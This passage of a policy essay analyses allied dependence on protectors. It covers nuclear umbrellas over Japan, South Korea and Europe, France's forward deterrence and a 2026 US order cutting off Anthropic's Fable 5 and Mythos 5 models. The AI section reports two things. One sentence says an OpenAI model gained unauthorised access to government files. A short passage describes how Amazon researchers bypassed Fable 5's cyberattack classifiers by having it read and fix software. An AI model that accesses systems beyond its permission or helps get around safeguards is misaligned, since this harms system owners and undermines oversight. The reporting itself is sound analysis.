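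The exception has a precedent. In March 2010, the month the government admitted the secret nuclear agreements, Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada told parliament that if Japan could not be kept safe without a temporary visit by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to decide whether to allow it, stake its political future on the decision and explain it to the public. Every later government has kept that position. However, Okada spoke only of a ship's visit, while the official in November 2026 spoke of bringing weapons into Japan, which could also cover storage on land.

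The practical question for now is whether Japan would allow visits by nuclear-armed ships. American attack submarines carry no nuclear weapons, but the United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile that they could carry in the 2030s. Blueconomy's *Giappone, il governo accelera sulla revisione dei principi non nucleari*, an Italian report on the revision of Japan's non-nuclear principles, says the junior coalition party cited possible visits by submarines carrying these missiles.

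A written exception would give the United States less than Sato's secret minute did, because a later Japanese government could still say no. Japanese voters would also know about it. Opponents reply that the change would weaken a policy that Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, has held for almost sixty years, and that it could raise tensions in the region. For a republican, an open exception is still better than a secret one, even if the weapons are the same.

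### Influence or reassurance

Consultation gives an ally influence if the protector sometimes acts differently because of it. The allies' best-documented success is the American decision not to rule out using nuclear weapons first, but they achieved it by ordinary lobbying, and many American officials also opposed ruling it out. The creation of the Nuclear Consultative Group is better evidence of allied influence. Washington had no such group for seventy years, and agreed to one only after a South Korean president had spoken of his country acquiring nuclear weapons. That influence came from the possibility of proliferation, as Phillips's argument about the 1970s would predict, before the group had held any consultations.

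Kyodo News reported a more direct case in 2025. In a joint computer exercise in February 2024 about a war over Taiwan, China hinted that it might use nuclear weapons. Japan's top officer asked his American counterpart to answer with a nuclear threat, and the Americans hesitated before agreeing. The Japanese government has not confirmed the report, and agreeing in an exercise does not commit a president to anything. But in Kyodo's account, an ally pressed its protector to run a greater nuclear risk, whereas critics of the umbrella usually imagine the protector drawing the ally into such risks.

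The allies have had less say in the larger American decisions. Sohn complains that the United States is changing the foundation of its guarantees without the allies' input, and cites the 2026 National Defense Strategy, which does not mention extended deterrence. The Cipher Brief's commentary *The Nuclear Umbrella is Bent, Not Broken* replies that the strategy asks European allies to take primary responsibility only for conventional defence. Both can be right about the text, but no South Korean or Japanese official had a recognised right to have the wording changed.

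Reassurance has had mixed results as well. Sohn borrows a distinction from Brad Roberts, a former American defence official, between what is sufficient to deter North Korea and what South Koreans find satisfying, which is close to Healey's 5% and 95%. Officials who attend the meetings may well feel better informed, but the Asan Institute's figures suggest that the Washington Declaration did not lastingly reduce public support for a South Korean bomb. Citizens cannot read the guidelines, so they have to judge the umbrella by what American presidents say.

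The timing of consultation also matters. A North Korean missile could reach Seoul within minutes, so a phone call in a crisis might be about retaliation for an attack that had already killed thousands of people. Sohn therefore wants South Korea to take part earlier, when planners set the targets and thresholds for nuclear use. The United States has let South Korea help plan its own supporting role, but not help set those targets or thresholds.

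## 2022–2026: European allies look for a second protector

While Japan and South Korea were asking the United States for a larger say, European governments began to doubt that American protection alone was enough. Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons, and the United States was planning to do less to defend Europe. European governments were less worried about consultation because most of them already had a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group.

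On 24 February 2022, as Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin warned that any country that got in the way would face consequences unlike any in its history. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. That September, shortly before annexing four Ukrainian regions, he promised to defend Russian territory by every available means and said he was not bluffing.

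Ukraine had no nuclear umbrella. It had given up the Soviet warheads on its soil in the 1990s in return for assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, none of which had promised to fight for it. Putin aimed his threats at Ukraine's supporters. Partly in response, NATO governments ruled out policing Ukrainian airspace and held back some longer-range weapons for a year or more, but they went on arming Ukraine.

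In November 2024 Russia revised its published nuclear doctrine to say that if a country without nuclear weapons attacks Russia with the support of a nuclear power, Russia will treat this as a joint attack by both. RAND, an American research institute, studied how European allies without nuclear weapons see this doctrine and the role of the British and French arsenals. Its team reviewed the literature, wrote hypothetical crises and discussed them in 18 interviews with researchers and think-tank staff from ten allied countries. None of those interviewed worked for a government. Such a small sample can show which arguments specialists make, but not how many governments or voters accept them.

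### NATO 3.0

Doubts about the United States grew at the same time. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced a plan it calls NATO 3.0. According to The National Interest (2026), European allies would take over primary responsibility for conventional deterrence, while the United States would remain the backbone of NATO's nuclear deterrent. The plan's main architect is Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, who wants to turn American attention towards Asia. In June the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told NATO ministers that the Pentagon was moving "rapidly and irreversibly" in this direction. *Separable, not Separate* (Vimont, 2026), a study for Carnegie Europe, quotes milder wording from the alliance's Ankara summit in July: "a stronger Europe in a stronger NATO".

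Washington has announced much smaller cuts than the press has reported. *The Coming Crisis of NATO Deterrence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists the May 2026 decisions, and *Europes crumbling defenses* (Miller, Edelman and Slocombe) adds earlier and later ones. The largest figure comes from an NBC report on the Pentagon's options, cited in Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026).

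| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 troops leave Romania | October 2025 | Announced |
| About 5,000 troops leave Germany | May 2026 | Announced |
| Long-range missile unit will not go to Germany | May 2026 | Announced |
| Brigade of 4,000–5,000 will not go to Poland | May 2026 | Announced, though other forces may go instead |
| A third of the F-15E and F-16 fighters, all eight refuelling tankers and 15 of 26 maritime patrol aircraft leave | June 2026 | Press report |
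| 25,000–40,000 of about 80,000 troops leave | September 2026 | Press report of options |

By November the largest cuts looked less likely. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reported that allies now expected a reduction of about 5,000. The sources said this was because the United States was pleased with higher European defence spending and was relying heavily on European bases for its war against Iran. In this case the United States needed its allies' bases and airspace.

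The Pentagon was due to finish its review of US forces in Europe in early December. It has postponed the results until 2027, according to Cotidianul's *Pentagonul a amânat până în 2027 evaluarea prezenței militare americane în Europa*, a Romanian report citing Polish television.

In 2025 Congress barred the Pentagon from cutting its forces in Europe below 76,000 troops without consulting allies and analysing the risks. This is a weak check on the protector's power. Großwald points out that the limit applied only to money for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026. Bloomberg adds that the administration could argue that its review, which collected comments from allies, already meets the conditions.

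### Do fewer troops mean a weaker guarantee?

Critics of NATO 3.0 say the American nuclear promise depends on American troops in Europe. *NATO 3.0 sau descurajarea tăiată în două* (Grumaz, 2026), a commentary by a retired Romanian general, takes up the argument of two American analysts, Rebecca Lissner and Turner Ruggi, who call the plan a dangerous bet. According to Digi24's *NATO 3.0, un pariu periculos*, they argue that it has always been hard to persuade an adversary that a president would risk New York for Riga, the capital of Latvia, and that those troops have made the threat more believable by serving as a tripwire. Colby's plan treats conventional and nuclear forces as separate matters.

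The tripwire argument is weaker than it looks, because the location of American troops matters more than their number. Schelling thought 7,000 were enough in Berlin, and even the largest reported cut would leave about 40,000 in Europe. But the largest contingent is in Germany, while the allies most exposed to a Russian attack are further east.

A better objection is that if Russia seized a strip of Estonia and the European armies could not retake it without American aircraft and missiles, the president would have to choose early between a nuclear strike and letting Russia keep it. McNamara spent the 1960s trying to avoid that choice. Colby's plan avoids it only if European forces grow at least as fast as American ones leave. Estonian officials, however, said that a reduction in American forces posed no critical risk because defence plans had long allowed for one, according to UA.News' *The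 Pentagon has postponed the announcement of its plans*.

Allies also have reason to worry about how Washington decides which troops to withdraw. In April 2026 Trump said he would probably pull troops out of Italy and Spain. Roderick-Fitch links this to the two countries' refusal to support American strikes on Iran in *Pentagon Mum On European Troop Review Timeline As Spain Ousts Socialist PM*. Miller and colleagues report that the administration sent every ally a questionnaire asking whether it agreed with Trump's policies, and they read this as an unspoken threat to reduce support for those that did not.

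If they are right, this matches Pettit's example of an agency that threatens to withhold assistance, and the policy at issue had nothing to do with defending Europe. The United States and Israel had also attacked Iran in February 2026 without consulting or even warning European governments, as Mertens and Woods note in *Foreign Affairs*.

### Reports of bombs in more countries

Washington may be ready to offer more nuclear weapons as it withdraws soldiers. On 2 June 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the United States was open to placing nuclear forces in European countries that do not now host them. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were reportedly interested in bases for aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs. *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026) adds that no agreement was imminent.

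Poland and Lithuania confirmed within two days that they were in talks about a larger nuclear role. But Ciobanu, McNeil and Toropin (2026), in *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence*, also report that a Polish deputy defence minister denied any plan to host the weapons, which he called an extremely serious matter. A NATO official told them that the alliance had been reviewing its nuclear posture for years and that the work was unrelated to American troop cuts, but the Financial Times' sources said a larger nuclear presence was meant to show that the umbrella would hold as American soldiers left.

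In November the Polish newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza reported that Warsaw had applied for a narrower role. According to UNN's summary of the report, *Polish pilots will be trained to operate F-35s equipped with nuclear bombs*, Polish pilots would train to deliver American bombs from F-35A aircraft, but the bombs would stay in other countries. Some allies had objected on the basis of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The same objection applies to Belgium, but the existing hosts can at least say that their arrangement is older than the treaty. NATO also told Russia in 1997 that it had no intention, plan or reason to place nuclear weapons on the territory of new members, though this was a political statement and not legally binding.

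More bases might reassure governments without deterring Russia any better. Fuhrmann and Sechser found no added protection from stationed weapons, and Sorg found that Washington placed them largely to assure allies. Poland's leaders do not seem to think American bombs are enough. The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, wants both to join American nuclear sharing and to develop nuclear cooperation with France, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

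### France's forward deterrence

Emmanuel Macron announced France's offer on 2 March 2026 at Île Longue, the base of the French missile submarines. He called it *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence. France would build more warheads for the first time in decades and stop publishing the size of its arsenal, which outside estimates put at about 290 operational warheads. France would also involve its neighbours in nuclear exercises and be ready to send nuclear-capable aircraft to their bases.

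French doctrine allows the use of nuclear weapons when the country's "vital interests" are at stake, and leaves those interests undefined. Macron said they have a European dimension, and asked whether France's closest partners could be in mortal danger without its own vital interests being affected. But he also said there would be "no guarantee in the strict sense of the term", according to War on the Rocks, an American site on military affairs. France might therefore use nuclear weapons to protect an ally as part of defending itself, but Macron did not promise that it would.

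*The Europeanization of Deterrence* (Tabatabai and Drennan 2026) quotes Macron as saying that "to be free, one must be feared". A republican would find this a strange definition, since Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can deal with each other without fear. It is also awkward for France's European partners, since none of them except Britain has nuclear weapons to make others fear them.

Ten countries have joined France's arrangement. The fullest account of how it works is *France's Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times.

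| Countries | Working with France? | American nuclear bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Germany, Netherlands | Yes | Host them, and their own crews would deliver them |
| Britain | Yes | Has its own weapons and may again host American ones |
| Poland | Yes | None, but reportedly wants to train pilots |
| Denmark, Finland, Greece, Norway, Sweden | Yes | None |
| Italy | Declined | Hosts them |
| Turkey | No | Hosts them |
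| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | No | None, but reportedly interested in hosting aircraft |

Finland was the last to join, on 14 September 2026, according to Defence24's *France embraces adaptive deterrence. Poland joins forward nuclear deterrence programme*. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said the country had no plans for nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime and wanted above all to be informed and involved. He expected the process to take ten to fifteen years.

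The Baltic states' absence is harder to understand, since few allies are more exposed to Russia. ICDS (2026), an Estonian research centre, says that Macron's silence about them does not mean they are unprotected, because the French plan is not an umbrella over named countries. A Russian attack on Estonia might well affect French interests. But the Baltic governments lack the regular channel to Paris that the ten partners have.

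### Ten groups and no common table

France has set up a separate steering group with each of the ten partners to discuss exercises, secure communications, early warning and intelligence. There is no joint meeting, so officials from partner countries phone one another afterwards to compare what the French have told them.

This looks more like the American alliances in Asia, where Japan and South Korea each dealt with Washington alone, than like NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. A protector can more easily play down an objection from one government than one from ten governments together. The allies had not prepared a joint position either. Carnegie India (2025) found at the end of that year that Europe still had no shared framework for deterrence, and that national debates were fragmented and often contradictory.

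The French president alone decides whether to use the weapons. Ifri, a French research institute, notes that Paris rejects any form of nuclear sharing, so no German or Polish pilot would carry a French missile. A minister from one partner country joked to the Wall Street Journal that the French would let his government take part "as much as the Americans". Macron's party insists on sole French control, and so does the far-right Rassemblement National. The offer has to be acceptable to the Rassemblement National because its leader, Marine Le Pen, leads the polls for the presidential election of spring 2027.

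### Sending French aircraft abroad

In peacetime, France's nuclear-capable Rafale fighters operate from a few bases at home, which Russia could attack with a small number of missiles. Under the plan, some of them could move to allied airfields in a crisis. Macron spoke of an "archipelago of forces" that would complicate an enemy's calculations. Russia would have to find and hit many more targets, and aircraft flying from Sweden or Poland would be closer to their own targets.

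French crews would fly the nuclear mission, and the host could supply the airfield, escort fighters and warning of an attack. Three partners had practised parts of this by November 2026:

- In July a French Rafale stayed temporarily at Nörvenich, a German air base near Cologne, according to Höller (2026), in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*, and French aircraft trained with German Eurofighters.
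- On 20 and 21 October British Typhoons escorted Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike. An analyst quoted in Ruitenberg (2026), in *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time*, called this a revolution for the French air crews, who had always operated in complete autonomy.
- From 16 to 18 November Rafales and a refuelling tanker trained with Swedish Gripens in northern Sweden. Defence24's *Sweden exercises with French nuclear forces. Who is next?* reports that they used no nuclear weapons. Swedish aircraft had taken part in NATO's own nuclear exercise only weeks before.

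These deployments give the hosts bargaining power, because France's aircraft would be safer if they could use allied airfields, and a host could refuse the aircraft. Accepting them would also make the host a more important target for Russia, so an ally that fears entrapment may not want them.

Military officials and analysts told the Wall Street Journal that France's nuclear cruise missile is a more serious threat to Russia than the American B61 bombs in Europe. A Rafale fighter can launch the missile at major Russian cities from a distance, while an aircraft carrying a B61 has to fly through Russian air defences to its target. But the comparison leaves out American submarines and long-range missiles, which are far more powerful than anything France has. Some Europeans suspect that Washington reserves those for its own defence.

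France is weaker in the range of responses it can offer. In *France’s forward deterrence strategy*, written for a Finnish research institute, Lavikainen (2026) argues that the plan does not attempt to provide an alternative umbrella, because France has not adopted flexible response, the policy of preparing nuclear strikes of different sizes for different situations. French doctrine provides for a single warning strike, followed by massive retaliation if the enemy does not stop. That leaves a president few choices between doing nothing and risking Paris to defend Warsaw.

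French planners also rely on uncertainty. Defence24 describes an approach that keeps adversaries unsure what France can do and where its limits are, even if this means releasing ambiguous or misleading information. This may make an enemy more careful, but it does not reassure allies, and it gives them less reason to believe what French officials tell them in a steering group.

### Britain and France

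The French plan followed an agreement with Britain, the other European nuclear power. In July 2025 Macron and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed the Northwood Declaration. They stated that each country's nuclear weapons were independent but could be coordinated, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. They did not say that the response would be nuclear.

A Nuclear Steering Group runs the cooperation. The French presidency and Britain's Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, chair it jointly, and officials and officers from both countries attend. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Dissuasion nucléaire* (2026) reports that the group met in London in November 2026. France modelled its steering groups with other partners on this one. But Britain can offer France something in return, because it has its own submarines at sea. Neither country controls the other's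 weapons.

Cameron (2026), in *How Feasible Is a European Nuclear Deterrent Without Washington?*, revisits his 2025 proposal that Britain and France jointly develop a nuclear umbrella for Europe. Such an umbrella would still depend partly on the United States. Britain builds its own warheads and its prime minister can order their use, but its submarines carry American-made Trident missiles, which the United States helps to maintain. Britain could keep using these missiles for some time after a break with Washington, but not indefinitely. Unlike France, it also commits its force to NATO.

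### Daalder's three options and his fourth

Ivo Daalder, the American ambassador to NATO from 2009 to 2013, set out Europe's choices in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. He describes a meeting earlier that year at which senior diplomats from several European countries were asked which of them still believed the United States would defend them, and none raised a hand. This is only one anecdote, but it involves the officials whom consultation is supposed to reassure.

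Actualno's summary of the article gives his three options and the weakness he finds in each.

| Option | What it would involve | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the American umbrella on new terms | Europe takes over conventional defence, and more allies, perhaps including Poland, host or share American bombs | More weapons do not restore trust that Washington would act |
| National arsenals | Countries such as Poland, Germany or Sweden build their own weapons | It would take years, damage the non-proliferation regime and could start an arms race and divide NATO |
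| A wider French role | Exercises, temporary deployments and closer consultation | France keeps sole control and gives no unconditional guarantee, so it cannot replace the United States |

One diplomat told Daalder that if you do not believe the United States would honour Article 5, extended deterrence is in effect dead. Daalder also warns that European bombs could lead American allies in Asia to build their own.

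He prefers a fourth option, a new bargain that keeps the United States involved but gives Europeans a larger role. The Americans would replace their gravity bombs with missiles that aircraft can fire from a safe distance. Britain and France would develop a long-range nuclear missile together, and the other Europeans would help pay for it and could carry it on their own aircraft. France would join the Nuclear Planning Group, whose European members would also meet without the Americans. In return, the non-nuclear allies would reaffirm that they will not build nuclear weapons.

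The American, British and French leaders would still make the final decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. The allies would gain influence over the strategy for when and how the weapons might be used, and South Korea has been asking for this kind of influence.

Daalder's fourth option would give the allies more say, but it would not convince the diplomats who kept their hands down that a president would act. The plan also needs France to share its weapons and join the planning group, both of which it has declined to do for decades.

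Some sceptics of France's own initiative support part of the plan. Edelman, in *America’s Nuclear Umbrella Is Open and Must Stay Open*, says that every effort should go into keeping and strengthening the American umbrella, and that France's first useful step would be to join the planning group. *Mind the Deterrence Gap* (2026), a report by the ENSG, a group of European specialists, considers another option, a common European deterrent. The participating countries would have to agree on who could order a launch, a question that contributed to the failure of the Multilateral Force in the 1960s.

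### Does a second protector reduce dependence?

In the invented example used earlier, the attacker stood to gain 10 and faced a 4% chance of American retaliation, which made its expected loss 8 and the attack worthwhile. Suppose that France also has a 10% chance of retaliating and would inflict a loss of 50. This adds 5 to the expected loss, bringing it to 13, so the attack is no longer worthwhile, although neither threat would have been enough alone.

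The ally remains exposed because, if the two decisions are independent, there is still about an 86% chance (0.96 × 0.90) that neither protector retaliates. A second protector can therefore strengthen deterrence considerably while doing little to reassure the ally. The gain in deterrence also depends on how Washington responds. If American leaders concluded that France was now protecting Europe and their chance of retaliating fell from 4% to 2%, Russia's expected loss would be 4 + 5 = 9, and Russia would again expect to gain from attacking.

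*The Archipelago and the Umbrella* (Stokes, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that forward deterrence can strengthen European security only if Paris coordinates carefully with NATO. Otherwise, allies may send Russia conflicting signals, quarrel over bases and worry more about the American umbrella. The French government has tried to avoid these problems by saying that its plan does not replace American protection, and Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, describes the plan as a supplement.

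For a republican, the second protector matters mainly because it could weaken the first one's hold. An American threat to abandon an ally over its policy on Iran would be less frightening if France might still help. Something similar has worked in trade. Mertens and Woods recount that when Trump threatened tariffs on countries that opposed his plans for Greenland, European governments persuaded him to back down by threatening large trade measures of their own. They could do so because the European Union is an economic power in its own right, but most of its members have no comparable leverage in nuclear matters.

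France also cannot supply everything that Washington does. European armies still depend on the United States for much of their planning, command and intelligence. *Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States suspended intelligence cooperation with Ukraine, including early warning of ballistic missiles. An ally that lost such warnings would be vulnerable however many French Rafale jets it hosted. The French plan includes new early-warning links, but they will take years to build. Mertens and Woods also point out that some of Europe's efforts at self-reliance have increased its dependence on the United States, since much of the extra defence money buys American weapons.

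So far, European allies have divided their dependence between two protectors more than they have reduced it. They rely on the United States for most of what they need in a war and on France to make Russia somewhat less certain of the outcome, and the American and French presidents each decide alone. Two protectors are less likely to fail at the same time than one is to fail alone, but both are now uncertain. Bruno Tertrais, a French nuclear specialist, told the Wall Street Journal that a president from Le Pen's party would make French deterrence less credible to Russia and less reassuring to allies. Her party has implicitly endorsed forward deterrence, but she has had warm relations with Putin. A senior defence official in one partner country expects both France and its allies to re-examine the partnership if she wins.

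## 2026: the United States cuts off and restores allies' access to advanced AI

In June 2026, while European governments were still settling the terms of France's nuclear offer, the United States cut foreigners off from two frontier AI models that European countries had begun to use. The models, both made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, were among the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

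Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations, which use it to defend computer systems under a programme called Project Glasswing. Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos, including some in healthcare, power and water, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

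### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which quotes a copy of the letter seen by Reuters.

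The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a series of tense calls with American officials in the preceding 24 hours. The company therefore had some warning. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that allied governments and businesses had none. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the calls Politico described were between Anthropic and Washington.

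The Commerce Department did not have other departments review the order either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that a letter of this kind did not need the sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give to licences, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Five explanations

Officials, the company and the press have explained the order differently, and not all of them did so on the record.

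| Reason for the order | Who gave it | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models | Lutnick, in the letter | Yes |
| Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic, on 30 June | Yes, as the company's account |
| Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken the finding to the government | The Wall Street Journal | No, and Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it |
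| The government had evaluated the risks of the model's spread | Kessler, before Congress | Yes, though he said another agency does such assessments |
| Anthropic would not cooperate, even after officials had spent hours "begging" | A senior White House official, to Politico | No |

These accounts are compatible. The model would be more dangerous in the hands of a hostile intelligence service if its safeguards could be bypassed, and the government could have turned to export controls after talks failed. But Lutnick did not give this reasoning in the letter. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, the letter cited the laws he was using but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

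Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the bypass amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix the flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities. It later reported that weaker models could find the same ones. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. However, about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter, arguing that its models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders.

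Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Reuters mentioned this dispute but quoted nobody who linked it to the order. A source close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

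### Whether Washington had the power

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a transparent process. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a rule about military intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd to use that rule against all foreign nationals. A defender of the order could reply that an intelligence service can buy access through a front company in a friendly country.

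Using a model from abroad may also not count as an export, because the user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer but never gets the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. A bill to extend the law to remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that some legislators thought the Commerce Department lacked this power.

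A congressional letter to Lutnick on 18 June said that this new use of export controls raised important questions for the whole American AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. American courts and legislators could therefore act as a check on the department, but allied governments could only lobby.

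### "Trusted partners" at the G7

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met at Evian-les-Bains in France three days after the order. Three unnamed diplomats told Reuters that the leaders had discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. One of them said the talks were mainly with Lutnick, on the fringes of the opening dinner on 15 June. Another said the partners could be countries or companies. On the record, the White House said only that it had an open line of communication with its allies and was still addressing its security concerns.

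In *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), the partisan American outlet Human Events relayed a less hopeful report that the allies would not get the models at all.

Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" again in a second letter on 26 June, but the partners were American. He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the beneficiaries as major US firms and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that the loss of the models had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

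### The order is withdrawn

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post, which cited his department's evaluation of the risk of diversion that the models "now presented". Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after less than three weeks' absence. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating with the American government over its international Glasswing partners.

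Anthropic had changed two things. It had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. And it had made promises to the US government:

- early access to its most capable models, and to their safeguards, for testing before release
- prompt reports of serious ways around the safeguards
- staff and computing power for joint research
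- work on a voluntary security standard for the industry

None of these promises was made to an allied government. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly on access by foreign nationals. Anthropic's explanation of the reversal described its work with the government and other companies but did not mention the G7 talks.

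Anthropic could not separate foreign customers from Americans, so American customers lost the models too and had good reason to complain. This probably helped the foreign customers. If developers learn to verify nationality reliably, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and fewer people with influence in Washington would object.

Before the United States restored access to the models, allied politicians warned about dependence on foreign technology. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said that British researchers had been studying the model, British companies testing it and British hospitals piloting it when a foreign government switched it off. Woodward and Rogoyski report a similar warning from Macron.

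The cutoff was brief, and the government gave a security reason for it, though it explained little. The allies did not lose access because of a dispute over their own policies. But Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), apparently a reposted Axios article, notes that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again when it sees fit. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's voluntary system for sharing models before release.

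OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had already released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of approved customers in late June, at the government's request and without a formal order.

### Allied demands before Ankara

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Politico, reports that the Europeans were tired of waiting for access. European Union institutions had openly demanded access to Mythos, but Washington had at first let only a few countries, including Britain, evaluate it. American agencies were also testing Mythos for cyber defence and digital espionage.

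Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that NATO had to adapt because any capability available to its adversaries was also available to its members, if they moved first. AI access was barely on the official agenda, and allies had to raise it informally. For nuclear weapons, NATO had spent the 1960s building a committee in which allies could question American plans.

Trump attributed the gap to American success, saying "we are leading everybody by a lot". His administration also criticised Europe for lacking a robust AI industry.

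### Britain's institute loses its early look

Britain had better access than most allies. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, regularly tested American models before release, so the British government learned early what they could do.

In late September Politico reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. An unnamed British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not immediately respond. The British government said on the record only that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and the companies.

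According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which relays British and American reports, the administration reasoned that the United States should check the models first because their developers were American. The companies did not object. Anthropic restricted the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg had reported that the institute got no explanation for being left out.

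The demand seemed mild, since Washington was asking to go first, not to keep the models from Britain permanently. But the institute's work is most useful before a model goes on sale, and a review with no published deadline could use up that time. Allies already faced real risks from AI models. In the same week, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

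The request also undercut the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations in New York that week proposing that the institute play a leading role in making AI safe. Trump rejected worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

### The decision is reversed in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped its request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, included no immediate comment from Trump's spokespeople or the companies. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed on the record that the institute would have access to the most powerful models before release. He said Britain had worked with the US government to "retain" access, although it had been without access for weeks.

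*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that The Telegraph credited Narayan's private lobbying for Britain's restored access. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought together ministers and technology executives. Neither explanation involves a right that Britain could invoke. As with the nuclear understandings of the 1950s, Britain did better than other allies by asking privately and persistently, and The Telegraph described its restored access as preferential.

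Narayan said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report. He also wanted Britain to develop more of the technology itself, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

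### The chip rule of November

The Commerce Department's next large step was aimed at China. On 15 November it issued a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips, which companies can rent in another firm's data centre without owning them. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, the rule took effect on 19 November. It restricts the supply of large amounts of computing power from data centres abroad to companies headquartered in China and some other countries, and certain operators must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

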